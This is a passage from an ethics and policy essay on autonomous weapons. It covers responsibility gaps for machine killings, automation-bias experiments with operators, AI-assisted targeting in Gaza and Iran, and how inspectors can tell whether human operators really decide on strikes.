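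Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that children can create a gap in responsibility. They say that when two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler in Britain in 1993, nobody was fully responsible if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But they deny that there is a gap when adults send children to fight. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for what those children did. He would be responsible even if his purposes had not been evil, just as someone who negligently lets a learner driver take a car out alone is responsible for the result. Likewise, the fact that a robot was nearly competent would not excuse the people who sent it to kill.

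This is a good answer to the premises about designers and commanders when the deployment was negligent, but it does not cover a machine that has proved more careful than human crews. A commander who released such a machine with good evidence of that would not resemble Kony, or a driving instructor who stayed at home. Two other replies deal with careful commanders.

### Answering for a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, also discusses a drone that bombs surrendering soldiers, but in his version the drone mistakes them for legitimate targets. He concedes that responsibility requires control and attacks the premise that the commander had none. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that:

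- if the commander gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

The commander does not control whether the munition destroys one particular troop carrier, because the carrier might have taken another road. But the commander does control whether people in the square face a risk of being killed by the munition, because they face that risk if the commander orders the release and not otherwise. Himmelreich argues that control over this risk is enough to ground part of the commander's responsibility.

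The commander also largely controls the size of the risk, since he can choose a 20-minute search over a 48-hour one. If he chose the longer search, he could hardly claim that he had no control over the result.

One difficulty is that Sparrow's premise concerns deaths, whereas Himmelreich shows only that the commander controls a risk. Two commanders might release identical munitions in identical circumstances. If one munition finds no target and the other kills three people, both commanders controlled the same risk, but only one owes anybody an explanation for a death. Himmelreich can say that people who knowingly run a risk must answer for it if the worst happens, as we expect of a driver who speeds through a village. But the commander can then explain only why the risk was worth running.

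Responsibility is also usually thought to require knowledge as well as control, and Himmelreich sets knowledge aside. If a weapon keeps changing, perhaps nobody can estimate its risk. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, the philosopher Miller (2025) argues that politicians and commanders are still morally responsible for the weapon's unjust harm if they knew, or should have known, that its results were unpredictable and deployed it anyway. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

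Himmelreich's claim applies only to commanders who had a real choice about deploying the weapon. An officer whose ship is about to be hit by a missile, and whose only defence is automatic, may not have had one. In that case the responsibility probably lies with whoever sent the ship out without an alternative. A commander might also say that a neighbouring unit would have released the same munition if he had refused. The people in the square would then have faced the risk whatever he did, so he would not meet the second part of the definition. Himmelreich offers the definition as sufficient for control, not as necessary, so failing to meet it doesn't excuse the commander, but holding him responsible requires some further reason.

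### A tolerable rate of failure

In the case of the careful commander, Simpson and Müller question the first premise, that someone must be responsible for every death of this kind. They start with the example of a bridge marked for 5 tons. If it collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is. But if the heaviest rain in 300 years brings it down, perhaps nobody is, because making the bridge strong enough to withstand that would have taken resources better used elsewhere. They call the degree of reliability that a system ought to have its "tolerance level".

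A weapon could have a tolerance level too. If it kills the wrong people in conditions it should have been able to handle, the blame falls on engineers who built it badly, soldiers who used it outside its limits, or a government that failed to regulate it. But nobody would be to blame for failures within the tolerance level, which might permit, for instance, one non-combatant hit for every hundred combatants attacked. Simpson and Müller call this a "blameworthiness gap" and accept it. They compare it to the case of a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in a small proportion of patients. The company may owe those patients compensation, but it does no wrong by selling a drug that is valuable overall.

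People who cross a bridge have accepted a small risk in return for a benefit, but villagers under a search area have not accepted the risk they face, and the soldiers who stayed at home are safer as a result. Simpson and Müller take this objection seriously and work through it using an example population of 20 million. The first two policies in the table come from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Who bears what risk of death | Expected deaths |
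|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone, 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| E | Everyone, 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 19 million people, 1 in 19 million; the other 1 million, 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| G | 10 million people, no risk; the other 10 million, 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| H | Everyone, 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but is unfair, because it makes a million people five times less safe than they were before. G leaves nobody worse off, although some people gain more than others. H would be fairer than G, but Simpson and Müller think that armies cannot achieve it, because sending a machine removes all risk to their own soldiers while leaving some for the other side's civilians. They conclude that using autonomous weapons can be fair if the risk to those civilians is lower than it would be with an all-human force and as low as technology allows. They thought that robots patrolling the border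 of eastern Ukraine for Russian armour would probably meet both conditions.

The conditions are stricter than they look. Simpson and Müller hold that people who impose a risk must be able to justify it to each person who bears it, so lowering the average risk is not enough. The munition might make the war safer for civilians overall but one farm track more dangerous, which is the pattern of policy F. The second condition seems to rule out releasing the munition unsupervised wherever an operator with an abort switch could have made it safer. Simpson and Müller also acknowledge that it is an open question whether such weapons would be safer than soldiers.

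The replies to Sparrow may not refute him, because he already makes room for accidents. He might accept a weapon that occasionally failed in ways nobody could reasonably prevent, provided its users normally answered for what it did. Himmelreich accepts only for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps are morally bad. He notes that his definition of a gap, which covers agents that can act but cannot bear responsibility, would include killings by animals. When a crocodile kills someone, people do not usually see the lack of anyone to blame as a moral failure. In war, however, somebody sent the weapon. That is a reason to want the sender to answer for what it does, and the replies to Sparrow suggest that the sender often can.

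### States, companies and the chain of command

Sparrow considers only the programmer, the commander and the machine. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the problem can be solved within the military chain of command. A minister approves a weapon, a general writes the rules for its use, a colonel assigns it to a mission, and each might answer for part of the outcome. Miller's "collective responsibility" is similar, a responsibility that several individuals hold jointly.

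When people share responsibility for a harm, each may end up with little of it. This does not always happen, since two people who plan a murder together are each fully responsible for it. But they both intend the death, whereas the minister and the colonel may each have made a reasonable decision that turned out badly only in combination with other decisions. Their combined fault may then still be less than the harm seems to call for.

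A bolder reply is that the state or the company is itself responsible, beyond any responsibility of the people who work for it. This rejects the assumption that there are no other candidates for responsibility. A state can explain itself, apologise, pay compensation and change its rules, and it outlasts the officials who made the decision. It can also know things that no individual commander knows, such as how often a munition has failed across all previous releases.

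However, philosophers disagree about whether organisations can be morally responsible. According to Himmelreich, groups are a standard example of agents that act without being responsible, and so of how responsibility gaps arise. Others, including Christian List and Philip Pettit, have argued that some groups can bear responsibility. If groups cannot, blaming the ministry for the munition replaces one agent that cannot be responsible with another. Even if they can, punishment is still a problem, because a fine on a state falls on taxpayers, many of whom may have opposed the war. This matters less for answerability and repair than for blame, because a state can explain what happened and look after the survivors without being made to suffer.

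### Accepting responsibility in advance

Sparrow thinks it would be unjust to punish an officer for something the officer could not control. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for whatever the machines do. This weakens Sparrow's objection to holding the commander responsible, since it is not obviously unfair to hold people to something they freely agreed to.

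The proposal would usefully change behaviour, because a general who expects to go to prison for a munition's mistakes will want it to search only briefly and to have tested well. But agreeing to take the blame for an act is different from having done it. A man may confess to his brother's crime and go to prison willingly, but the victim will still resent the brother. If the general signed because somebody had to, the families of the dead know who accepted the blame, but not whether that person ever thought about people like their relatives. Sparrow wanted the families to have reasons for the deaths as well as the name of someone responsible.

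*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) suggests a more demanding form of advance commitment, modelled on the advance care directive, in which people state what medical treatment they want in case they can no longer decide. An "advance control directive" would set out what autonomous systems may do in future operations that are too fast or too slow for human attention. Decision-makers would prepare it with experts, away from the pressure of battle, and would train with the systems in simulations slowed down or sped up so that people could follow each decision.

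A commander who had gone through this would know far more than the general with the blank cheque. The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a patient's directive concerns their own body, while a commander's concerns what happens to other people. A directive also cannot anticipate every situation. It can rule out attacks on anyone who surrenders, but that clause is useless if the munition cannot detect a surrender. The person who signed it would then have known of the danger and gone ahead, which strengthens the case for holding them responsible.

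### The crew that surrendered

Suppose the commander releases the invented munition for 20 minutes against a column that reconnaissance has just seen entering the square. In the fourteenth minute, one troop carrier pulls over. Its three crew members climb out, tie a white shirt to the aerial and stand beside the vehicle with their hands up. The carrier still has the heat and outline of a troop carrier, so the munition dives at it and kills all three.

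The case differs from Sparrow's because the munition did not decide to kill prisoners. It had no way of registering that anybody had surrendered. The people behind it were in different positions:

| | What could they foresee? | What could they control? | What can they justify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | That the sensors would not recognise a surrender | The profile, the sensors, and whether the munition has an abort link | Building the munition, if the buyers knew about this |
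| Commander | That a crew might surrender during the search, but not which one | Whether to release it, where, for how long, and with or without an operator | Attacking the column |
| Operator, if there is one | This surrender, if the video showed it | Aborting, if the link worked and there was time | Letting the search go on, if nothing looked wrong |
| State | That crews will surrender to munitions like this sooner or later | Buying the munition, and the rules for using it | Having the munition at all, if the alternatives are worse |

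The designer is to blame if the company hid the limitation. If the company warned the army clearly, most of the responsibility moves to the people who used the munition, although one can still fairly ask the designer why it has no abort link.

Whether the commander is to blame depends on the circumstances. If the column was advancing quickly and its morale showed no sign of breaking, a surrender within 20 minutes was unlikely, and the commander may have been right to accept the risk. But if the commander's own side had spent the night dropping leaflets urging those crews to give up, a surrender was to be expected, and releasing a weapon that could not recognise one would be reckless. Releasing the munition without an operator would also be hard to excuse if one was available.

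An operator who could see the white shirt on the screen, had time to act and did nothing is the person most directly to blame. If the screen showed only a symbol, or the picture arrived two seconds before impact, she could do very little. If there was no operator, the question is who decided not to have one.

A state can foresee deaths that an individual commander cannot. Suppose, for illustration, that one release in 500 kills a crew that has surrendered. A commander who releases one munition can reasonably expect that this will not happen. A defence ministry that authorises 2,000 releases should expect about four such cases, and the chance of at least one is 98%. The same reasoning applies to any small risk that many people run separately. The ministry must therefore be able to explain why it accepted the deaths it could foresee and what it did to make them rarer.

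*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, argues that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that software can make them less so by recording what information a commander considered and which options the commander rejected. Such a record could show whether the commander knew about the leaflets.

So it is hard to find a complete responsibility gap in this case. The commander is answerable for releasing the munition whatever happened that morning, and the state is answerable for its rules. If everyone took proper care, there may be nobody to blame, but that can happen with artillery too. The loss is that, with the unsupervised munition, nobody decided whether to shoot the three men with their hands up, even if a responsible officer can be named afterwards. A gunner aiming at the carrier would have seen them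 and had to make that decision.

### Whether the case for control survives

If there is no responsibility gap, critics of autonomous weapons lose one of their simplest arguments, because they cannot say that nobody would be responsible for the deaths the invented munition causes. If Sparrow is right, they could still say this of a future machine with goals of its own, but governments are unlikely to make rules for present weapons on that basis.

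The ICRC's requirement covers both human agency and moral responsibility, however, and the dispute over the gap mainly concerns responsibility. Even there, the replies to Sparrow hold people responsible for something other than the strike itself. Himmelreich's commander answers for a risk, Simpson and Müller's government for a tolerance level, and Devitt's decision-makers for a directive. People should answer for these things, and a society in which nobody could would be worse off. But none of them is a reason for killing the three men beside the carrier, and the ICRC's standard requires such a reason. Amoroso and Tamburrini also treat the two issues separately, so closing the accountability gap would not remove their requirement that a moral agent make the decision.

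The replies also depend on control. The commander can answer for a risk only if he was free not to take it and knew roughly how large it was. A tolerance level means nothing without testing, limits on use and somebody to enforce them. Miller thinks there is arguably no moral responsibility gap, but he still wants to prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop, because only human beings can understand moral principles and act on them as such. His position shows that one can consistently reject Sparrow's argument and keep much of its conclusion. In his later paper *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow turned to respect for the people such weapons kill. Jenkins and Purves answered it in a paper with the same title.

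Simpson and Müller would disagree. They think the crucial question is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly, and they expect the feeling that death by machine is disrespectful to fade as robots become familiar, as it did with artillery. Someone who agrees with them would ask how often deaths like those of the surrendered crew happen, and whether a better sensor or an operator would have prevented them. Someone who shares the ICRC's view would ask the same questions, but would also object that nobody had decided to kill those men.

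## Checking that the human in control is really deciding

An operator with a video feed and an abort switch might have saved the three men beside the carrier, but only if she had looked at the video and thought about it. People who work with machines sometimes approve a machine's proposal without forming their own view, and the log records an approval either way.

An operator can exercise agency while agreeing with a machine. If she examines a vehicle, finds good reason to destroy it and approves the strike, she has decided on the attack, even though software suggested it first. But if she would have approved anything the software recommended, she has not decided, even when the vehicle turns out to be an enemy tank. The difference depends on what she would have done if the recommendation had been wrong. A single approval is not enough to tell, but researchers can find out by deliberately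 giving people wrong recommendations, and an army can learn something from a long run of approvals.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad guidance, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, or under-trust, in which people reject a machine's advice despite having evidence that it is better than their own judgement.

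Both faults have contributed to deaths. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence units killed three airmen on their own side in two separate incidents. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a complicated series of simultaneous human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking and identification systems, which should distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, were partly at fault, but the organisation also had an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. That practice matters most for agency, because a crew that routinely accepts the machine's classification needs a reason to depart from it and may have very little time to find one. Even a conscientious crew can therefore fire on an aircraft without anyone having decided that it should be attacked.

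The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. On that account, the crew exercised agency by overruling the machine, and they made a terrible mistake. Telling crews to trust their machines less might have helped in 2003, but it would have been the wrong advice for the Vincennes. Armed forces therefore have to check whether their people are deciding and, separately, whether they decide well.

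### What people do when a machine disagrees with them

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They had seven or ten seconds to look, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds they then received advice labeled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

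People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. The differences are only a few percentage points, though, and the measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. It therefore shows how much people relied on the advice, but not whether they relied on it too much.

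Kahn and colleagues come closer to measuring over-reliance. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also young and had been to university. In the easier rounds, people could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features. Among those rounds, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the ones with AI advice, and the comparison group in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

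Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference. The cadets seemed to consider how well their adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that it had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told that it was still in testing, whereas the public made almost no distinction. But the public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, against 77% for the cadets, so they had some reason to take advice. The statistical analysis adjusts for practice scores, but it cannot show that training caused the difference.

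In the same experiment, both groups "rejected" correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. The number of rounds suggests that this figure includes people who had already given the right answer and kept it. If so, the figure is weak evidence of under-trust.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. Their participants played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had been. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then chose again and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

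| | First experiment (135 people, laboratory) | Second experiment (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed it when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Random disagreement did harm because most of the first answers were right, so the robot mostly disagreed with right answers. In the second experiment, someone who ignored the robot would have stayed at about 65% correct, and someone who always gave way would have fallen to about 35%. The actual result was much closer to 35%. It made little difference whether the robot looked human or was a camera on a stand that gave its verdict in a text box.

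It can be reasonable to defer to someone more capable, and in the second experiment the participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Nobody told them which answers were correct, so they could not find out that they were wrong about this. But the robot's agreement also made people about 16 percentage points more confident, although it carried no information. When an operator says she was sure about a target, her confidence may therefore come only from the machine's agreement.

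*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian experiment that had the opposite result. Officer cadets controlling a remote gun watched 20-second clips in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried text labels like those added by image-recognition software, and some of them were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference, either to 54 cadets who saw clear footage or to another 27 who saw blurred footage. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake, even when later labels were right.

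With so few people, the experiment could have missed a real effect. It does show that people can judge independently and still judge badly. For one set of clear clips shown with a wrong label, the researchers used a model to estimate the chance of a correct decision. It was 94% when a man in military clothing carried a rifle, but only 32% when he carried an oddly shaped camera. By that estimate, most cadets would have shot the man with the camera, and correct labels did not measurably help. The cadets generally remained confident even when they were wrong.

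Much of the difference between these results probably comes from whether people could check the advice. The Australian cadets could see the rifle or the camera for themselves, and the West Point cadets could compare the wing with the guide, but Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. They were also students and members of the public rather than cadets, so the comparison is imperfect. If the comparison is roughly right, an operator's ability to resist a bad recommendation depends as much on what she can see as on her character or training, and an operator who sees only the software's symbol on a map has nothing to check it against.

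### From the laboratory to combat

The participants in these experiments knew that nobody would die. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedure and was meant to make people feel that the stakes were grave. Some of the Australian cadets found their clips slow and felt no urgency, though a real watch can last for hours. The experiments also tested people alone, whereas a soldier has a superior, orders and colleagues who may be under fire, any of which might make deference more or less likely.

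These studies may make people look more independent than they would be in the field, because the advice was wrong about half the time, which gave anyone paying attention a chance to notice. A fielded system would be right far more often, and Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. At the earlier invented rate of one wrong match every 20 hours, about four in five of the 48-hour munition's four-hour shifts would pass without an error, so most operators would come to believe that it is always right.

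None of these experiments tested the munition supervisor's situation. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design could only detect errors of commission. A supervisor who can abort a strike but does not have to approve it makes errors of omission, because the men beside the carrier die if she does nothing. Assuming that the cadets' low error rate carries over to her would be risky, because their default was to keep their own answer, while hers is to let the munition strike.

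In the preprint *Split-Second Decisions*, researchers asked military cadets and officers to play drone operators and decide whether to bomb a position, with more or less time and with or without AI advice. Some of the advice was obviously wrong. Participants were more likely to make the wrong choice when the AI recommended it, but having less time did not strengthen this effect. Guaranteeing operators a minimum number of seconds would therefore not be enough to prevent automation bias, at least in tasks like this one, though they still need enough time to take in what is on the screen.

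### Taking over without warning

An operator who has been monitoring an automated system may suddenly have to take over without understanding the situation. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disengaged over the Atlantic after ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors. The pilots misread the situation, let the aircraft stall and never recovered it, and all 228 people on board died.

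The anthropologist Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, discusses that crash together with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The plant's automatic systems shut the reactor down correctly, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. They had full authority to intervene and used it, but their information made the wrong action look right.

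Much the same could happen with the munition. Suppose the supervisor has watched an empty road for three hours when a vehicle matches the profile, and the munition will strike in 15 seconds unless she aborts. She has to find the vehicle in the picture, see whether anyone is near it, remember what the commander wanted the attack to achieve and judge whether that still makes sense. If she has been following the column, she may need only a few of those seconds. If the alert is her first notice of the vehicle, 15 seconds may be far too short to decide whether to abort, even if it is long enough to press the button. Keeping her informed between alerts would help her more than a few extra seconds to respond.

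### The moral buffer

Some people mentally shift responsibility to the machine. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, which considers military systems in particular, the engineer Cummings (2006) argues that computer interfaces for systems that can harm people risk creating a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that lets people separate themselves ethically from their own actions. The danger is greater when users see the interface as a legitimate authority.

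Automation bias leads operators to trust a machine's answer too much, while the moral buffer leads them to see the killing as the machine's act. They can occur separately. An operator may check a recommendation carefully, find it correct, and still feel that the software did the killing.

Salatino and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, looked for this effect in cadets who played drone operators deciding whether to attack enemies when bystanders might be harmed. The cadets decided once without help, once with an AI that favoured attacking and once with one that favoured restraint. In the morally difficult cases the AI's advice influenced their decisions, and with both AIs they reported feeling less responsible.

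Salatino and colleagues also measured the cadets' sense of agency indirectly and found, more surprisingly, that it rose in the morally difficult cases. Indirect tests commonly ask people to estimate the short interval between their action and its effect, which tends to feel shorter when they feel that they caused the effect. A person's sense of agency can therefore increase while the responsibility they report decreases.

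Neither implicit measures of agency nor self-reports are a good test of whether a particular operator decided. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* reports that junior cadets had a weaker implicit sense of agency than civilians even when they were free to choose, which the researchers attribute to the military environment. A low score might therefore reflect military training more than anything about the machine. Self-reports are no more reliable. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decision-making in the military, some participants had a robot as their adviser and others had a human. Nobody in the robot group described following its advice blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." They may all have been right about themselves, but Holbrook's participants gave way to a random adviser in most cases, and few people would describe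 that as blind obedience while they were doing it.

An operator who feels less responsible for a strike she approved is no less responsible for it, since she still owes others her reasons. The feeling matters because a person who expects the machine to take the blame has less motive to look closely. In *Split-Second Decisions*, participants felt less responsible when they worked with the AI, especially when time was short, but seemed to take back some of the responsibility when its advice was wrong. If that is typical, the moral buffer is strongest when the machine seems to be doing well. Johnson, in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, extends the worry about lost moral agency from individual operators to strategic decisions in a crisis.

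### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Software that recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon, but it raises the same question of whether the person who approves a target is really deciding. Most of what outsiders know about its use in war comes from press reports, which do not all agree.

Kahn and colleagues state that Israeli forces in Gaza have used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and to search large databases of suspected combatants. The most widely discussed claim in early reporting on Lavender was that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Relying on a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They are choosing between conflicting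 news reports. Records of how long operators took, what they looked at and how often they refused could settle the question, but Kahn and colleagues give no such figures.

The later account would be more reassuring about the operators than about human agency. Suppose commanders had accepted 90% confidence, to use an invented number, and the software's confidence was accurate. Of 1,000 people who scored exactly 90%, about 100 would be the wrong people. The commanders would have made a real decision, with reasons they could be asked to give, but it would be a decision about an error rate. Somebody would still have to decide about each of the 1,000 people, and if the operators treated the score as settling the matter, nobody made that decision, however long each approval took.

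The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, an Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If the two handled similar numbers of targets, the human time spent on each fell to about a hundredth. The staffing figures do not show whether the time was saved on collating maps and reports, which would be harmless, or on checking whether a building is still a barracks, which would be worrying.

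In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively, and information that had taken hours or days to reach senior commanders reached them in minutes. Kahn and colleagues link this to American forces' ability to attack thousands of targets in a short period. Faster delivery is compatible with slow, careful approval, since a commander who gets a file a day earlier could in principle spend the whole day reading it. The important question is whether commanders did so when thousands of targets were waiting, which we cannot tell from the reported speed.

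### The nearest person and the chain behind them

After a wrong strike, investigators usually find a person who pressed a button, but that person may have had limited control over the technology. Elish calls an operator who is blamed in this situation a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the driver, and in Elish's comparison the operator takes the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology.

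Two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, one headline blamed it mainly on human error. The presidential commission concluded that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures. The operators did make serious mistakes, but the control room hid information they needed, and the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filter that clogged and started the accident. Elish makes a similar point about the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, after which the safety driver faced possible criminal charges.

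A munition's supervisor could easily end up in this position. The army can point to her abort switch and say that a human was in control throughout. But other people will have set the 15-second window, chosen a map symbol over a video picture, written the target profile and decided how many munitions one person watches. In a large operation, people along the chain of command share control, and they exercise much of it before the operator sits down. Kahn and colleagues write that if standing procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, a bad result is caused by senior officers' decision, not the operator's bias. The Patriot units' default to automated settings looks like an example.

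Spreading control in this way can be proper, and no single person could run a campaign alone. But the operator may take blame that belongs higher up, or everyone may assume that someone else made the decision. Suppose an analyst passes on a lead for others to check, a planner adds it to a list because an analyst found it, a lawyer confirms that the target would be lawful if the analyst is right, and the operator approves it because it has come through three offices. Each has done a reasonable job, but possibly none of them has judged that these people should be attacked now. An inspector who checked only the operator would miss this. The inspector has to ask where in the chain somebody made that judgement, then look for signs of it there.

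### Signs that an inspector could look for

A person's state of mind leaves traces. None proves that somebody decided, but several together can make it likely or unlikely.

The time an operator took to decide means little unless it is compared with how much she had to take in. A gunner can decide within a second about a man he is looking at, but nobody can read a 30-page target file in 20 seconds. Logs could also record whether she opened the video or the second source. This is better evidence than a timer, because a person can wait out a minimum delay without considering the decision.

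People have formal authority to refuse almost everywhere, but it matters whether they use it and what happens to them when they do. A system pushes people towards approval if refusing requires a written explanation and a call to a superior while approving takes one click, or if it strikes when nobody responds.

Written reasons are most useful if the operator records her own view before she sees the recommendation, because reasons written afterwards are easier to invent. Holbrook and colleagues also suggest giving people time to deliberate before the advice arrives, since a similar measure reduced over-reliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. They also suggest giving advice only when the person asks for it. One crude test of a recorded reason is whether it fits another target from the same day equally well. If it does, as "matched profile, armoured vehicle" would, it was not a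 reason for attacking this one.

The refusal rate is the easiest sign to count, but also the easiest to misread. In an invented example, three operators each receive 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong.

| Operator | Refusals | Wrong recommendations refused | Wrong recommendations approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Refuses one in 20 at random | 50 | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 |
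| Examines each one | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The second and third operators refuse at the same rate, but only the third is deciding about the targets. A commander who set a quota for refusals would get more operators like the second. A refusal rate of zero does not always show rubber-stamping either, because a careful operator would have nothing to refuse if the system were right every time.

An army can test whether operators are really checking a system's recommendations by slipping wrong ones into an exercise. If it plants ten, and a careful operator would catch each with a probability of one half, the chance that she misses all ten is less than one in a thousand. An operator who misses them all is almost certainly not checking. This test is safer in training than in a live operation, where a planted target could lead to a real strike. But people who expect a test will look harder than usual,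 so the result is a best case.

| Sign | What to examine | Grounds for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Time from alert to approval, compared with the time needed to take in the evidence; how many targets one person handled per shift | Approvals faster than anyone could read or watch what they were approving |
| Information | Whether the operator could see the target independently of the software, and whether she looked | Only the software's own symbol or score; sources left unopened |
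| Authority to refuse | What refusing involves; what happened to people who refused; what the system does if nobody responds | Refusing takes far more effort than approving, or silence leads to a strike |
| Recorded reasons | Reasons recorded before the recommendation appeared, and whether they fit only this target | The same wording for many targets, or the software's output repeated as a reason |
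| Refusals | Which recommendations people refused, and how many planted errors they caught | No refusals from a system with known errors; refusals unrelated to whether the advice was right |

A 20-minute search may produce only two or three strikes, too few to calculate a meaningful rate. Reviewers then have to use the operator's training record to see how she responded to planted errors, and use the recording of her screen and what the commander wrote before the release as evidence about the strike itself. The commander who approved the munition because planning software had put it next on the list would have had plenty of time, good information and the power to refuse. The only sign that he hadn't really decided might be that he gave no reason for his approval.

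## Why the standard is strictest when people are the target

The ICRC thinks striking a person differs ethically from striking a tank, and it considers the type of target perhaps the most important circumstance in judging an autonomous weapon. Its concerns about human agency, moral responsibility and human dignity are most acute when the weapon attacks people directly. Human dignity here means a person's worth, which forbids others to treat them as a mere object. If killing people by matching them to a profile violates that worth, the ICRC's call for a ban on weapons that target people would stand however accurate the weapons became.

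### From a missile to a man on foot

Suppose an army has three autonomous weapons. One shoots down incoming missiles, another attacks armoured vehicles, and the third is a variant of the second that attacks soldiers on foot.

Nobody is inside a missile, so shooting one down kills no one unless debris hits somebody or the weapon has mistaken an aircraft for a missile. The user's reason for the attack also holds until the strike, because a missile cannot surrender and the sensor measures the speed and course that make it dangerous. Few people would ask an officer to justify destroying a particular incoming missile, though they might ask what else was in the sky.

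When the munition works as designed and destroys a troop carrier, it kills people its profile does not describe. People who drive armoured vehicles into battle are nearly always combatants, so this is less reckless than it sounds. Tanks also have distinctive outlines and heat signatures, and Sparrow accepts in *Robots and Respect* that, in a confined area of fighting, machines might pick them out more reliably than humans do. He sees the main obstacle there as recognising when a crew has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight. He thinks "surrender beacons" might be more practicable for vehicles than for individual soldiers, though a wounded crew might be unable to switch one on.

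The variant that attacks soldiers needs a profile of a human being, but a person's legal protection does not depend on shape or temperature. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) explains that the law protects civilians and anyone who is in the enemy's power, defenceless through wounds, sickness or unconsciousness, or clearly trying to surrender. The ICRC describes the signature of an enemy combatant as both extremely broad and highly specific, and liable to change from one moment to the next. A boy forced by fighters to carry a rifle may give the same sensor readings as a volunteer.

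The problem is worse when civilians far outnumber soldiers. Suppose the munition correctly classifies 99% of soldiers and 99% of villagers, and the square contains 50 enemy soldiers and 5,000 villagers. It would identify about 50 soldiers and about 50 villagers as targets, so about half of its strikes would be on the wrong people. To reduce that share to one in a hundred, it could mistake no more than about one villager in 10,000 for a soldier.

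| Target | What the profile describes | Who dies if the weapon works as designed | What could make the strike wrong after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | The threat itself | Nobody | An aircraft or bystanders in the way |
| Crewed armoured vehicle | The vehicle, but not its crew | The crew | Surrender, wounds, or civilians nearby |
| Soldier on foot | A human body and perhaps what it carries | The person who matched | Surrender, wounds, or a mistake about who the person is |

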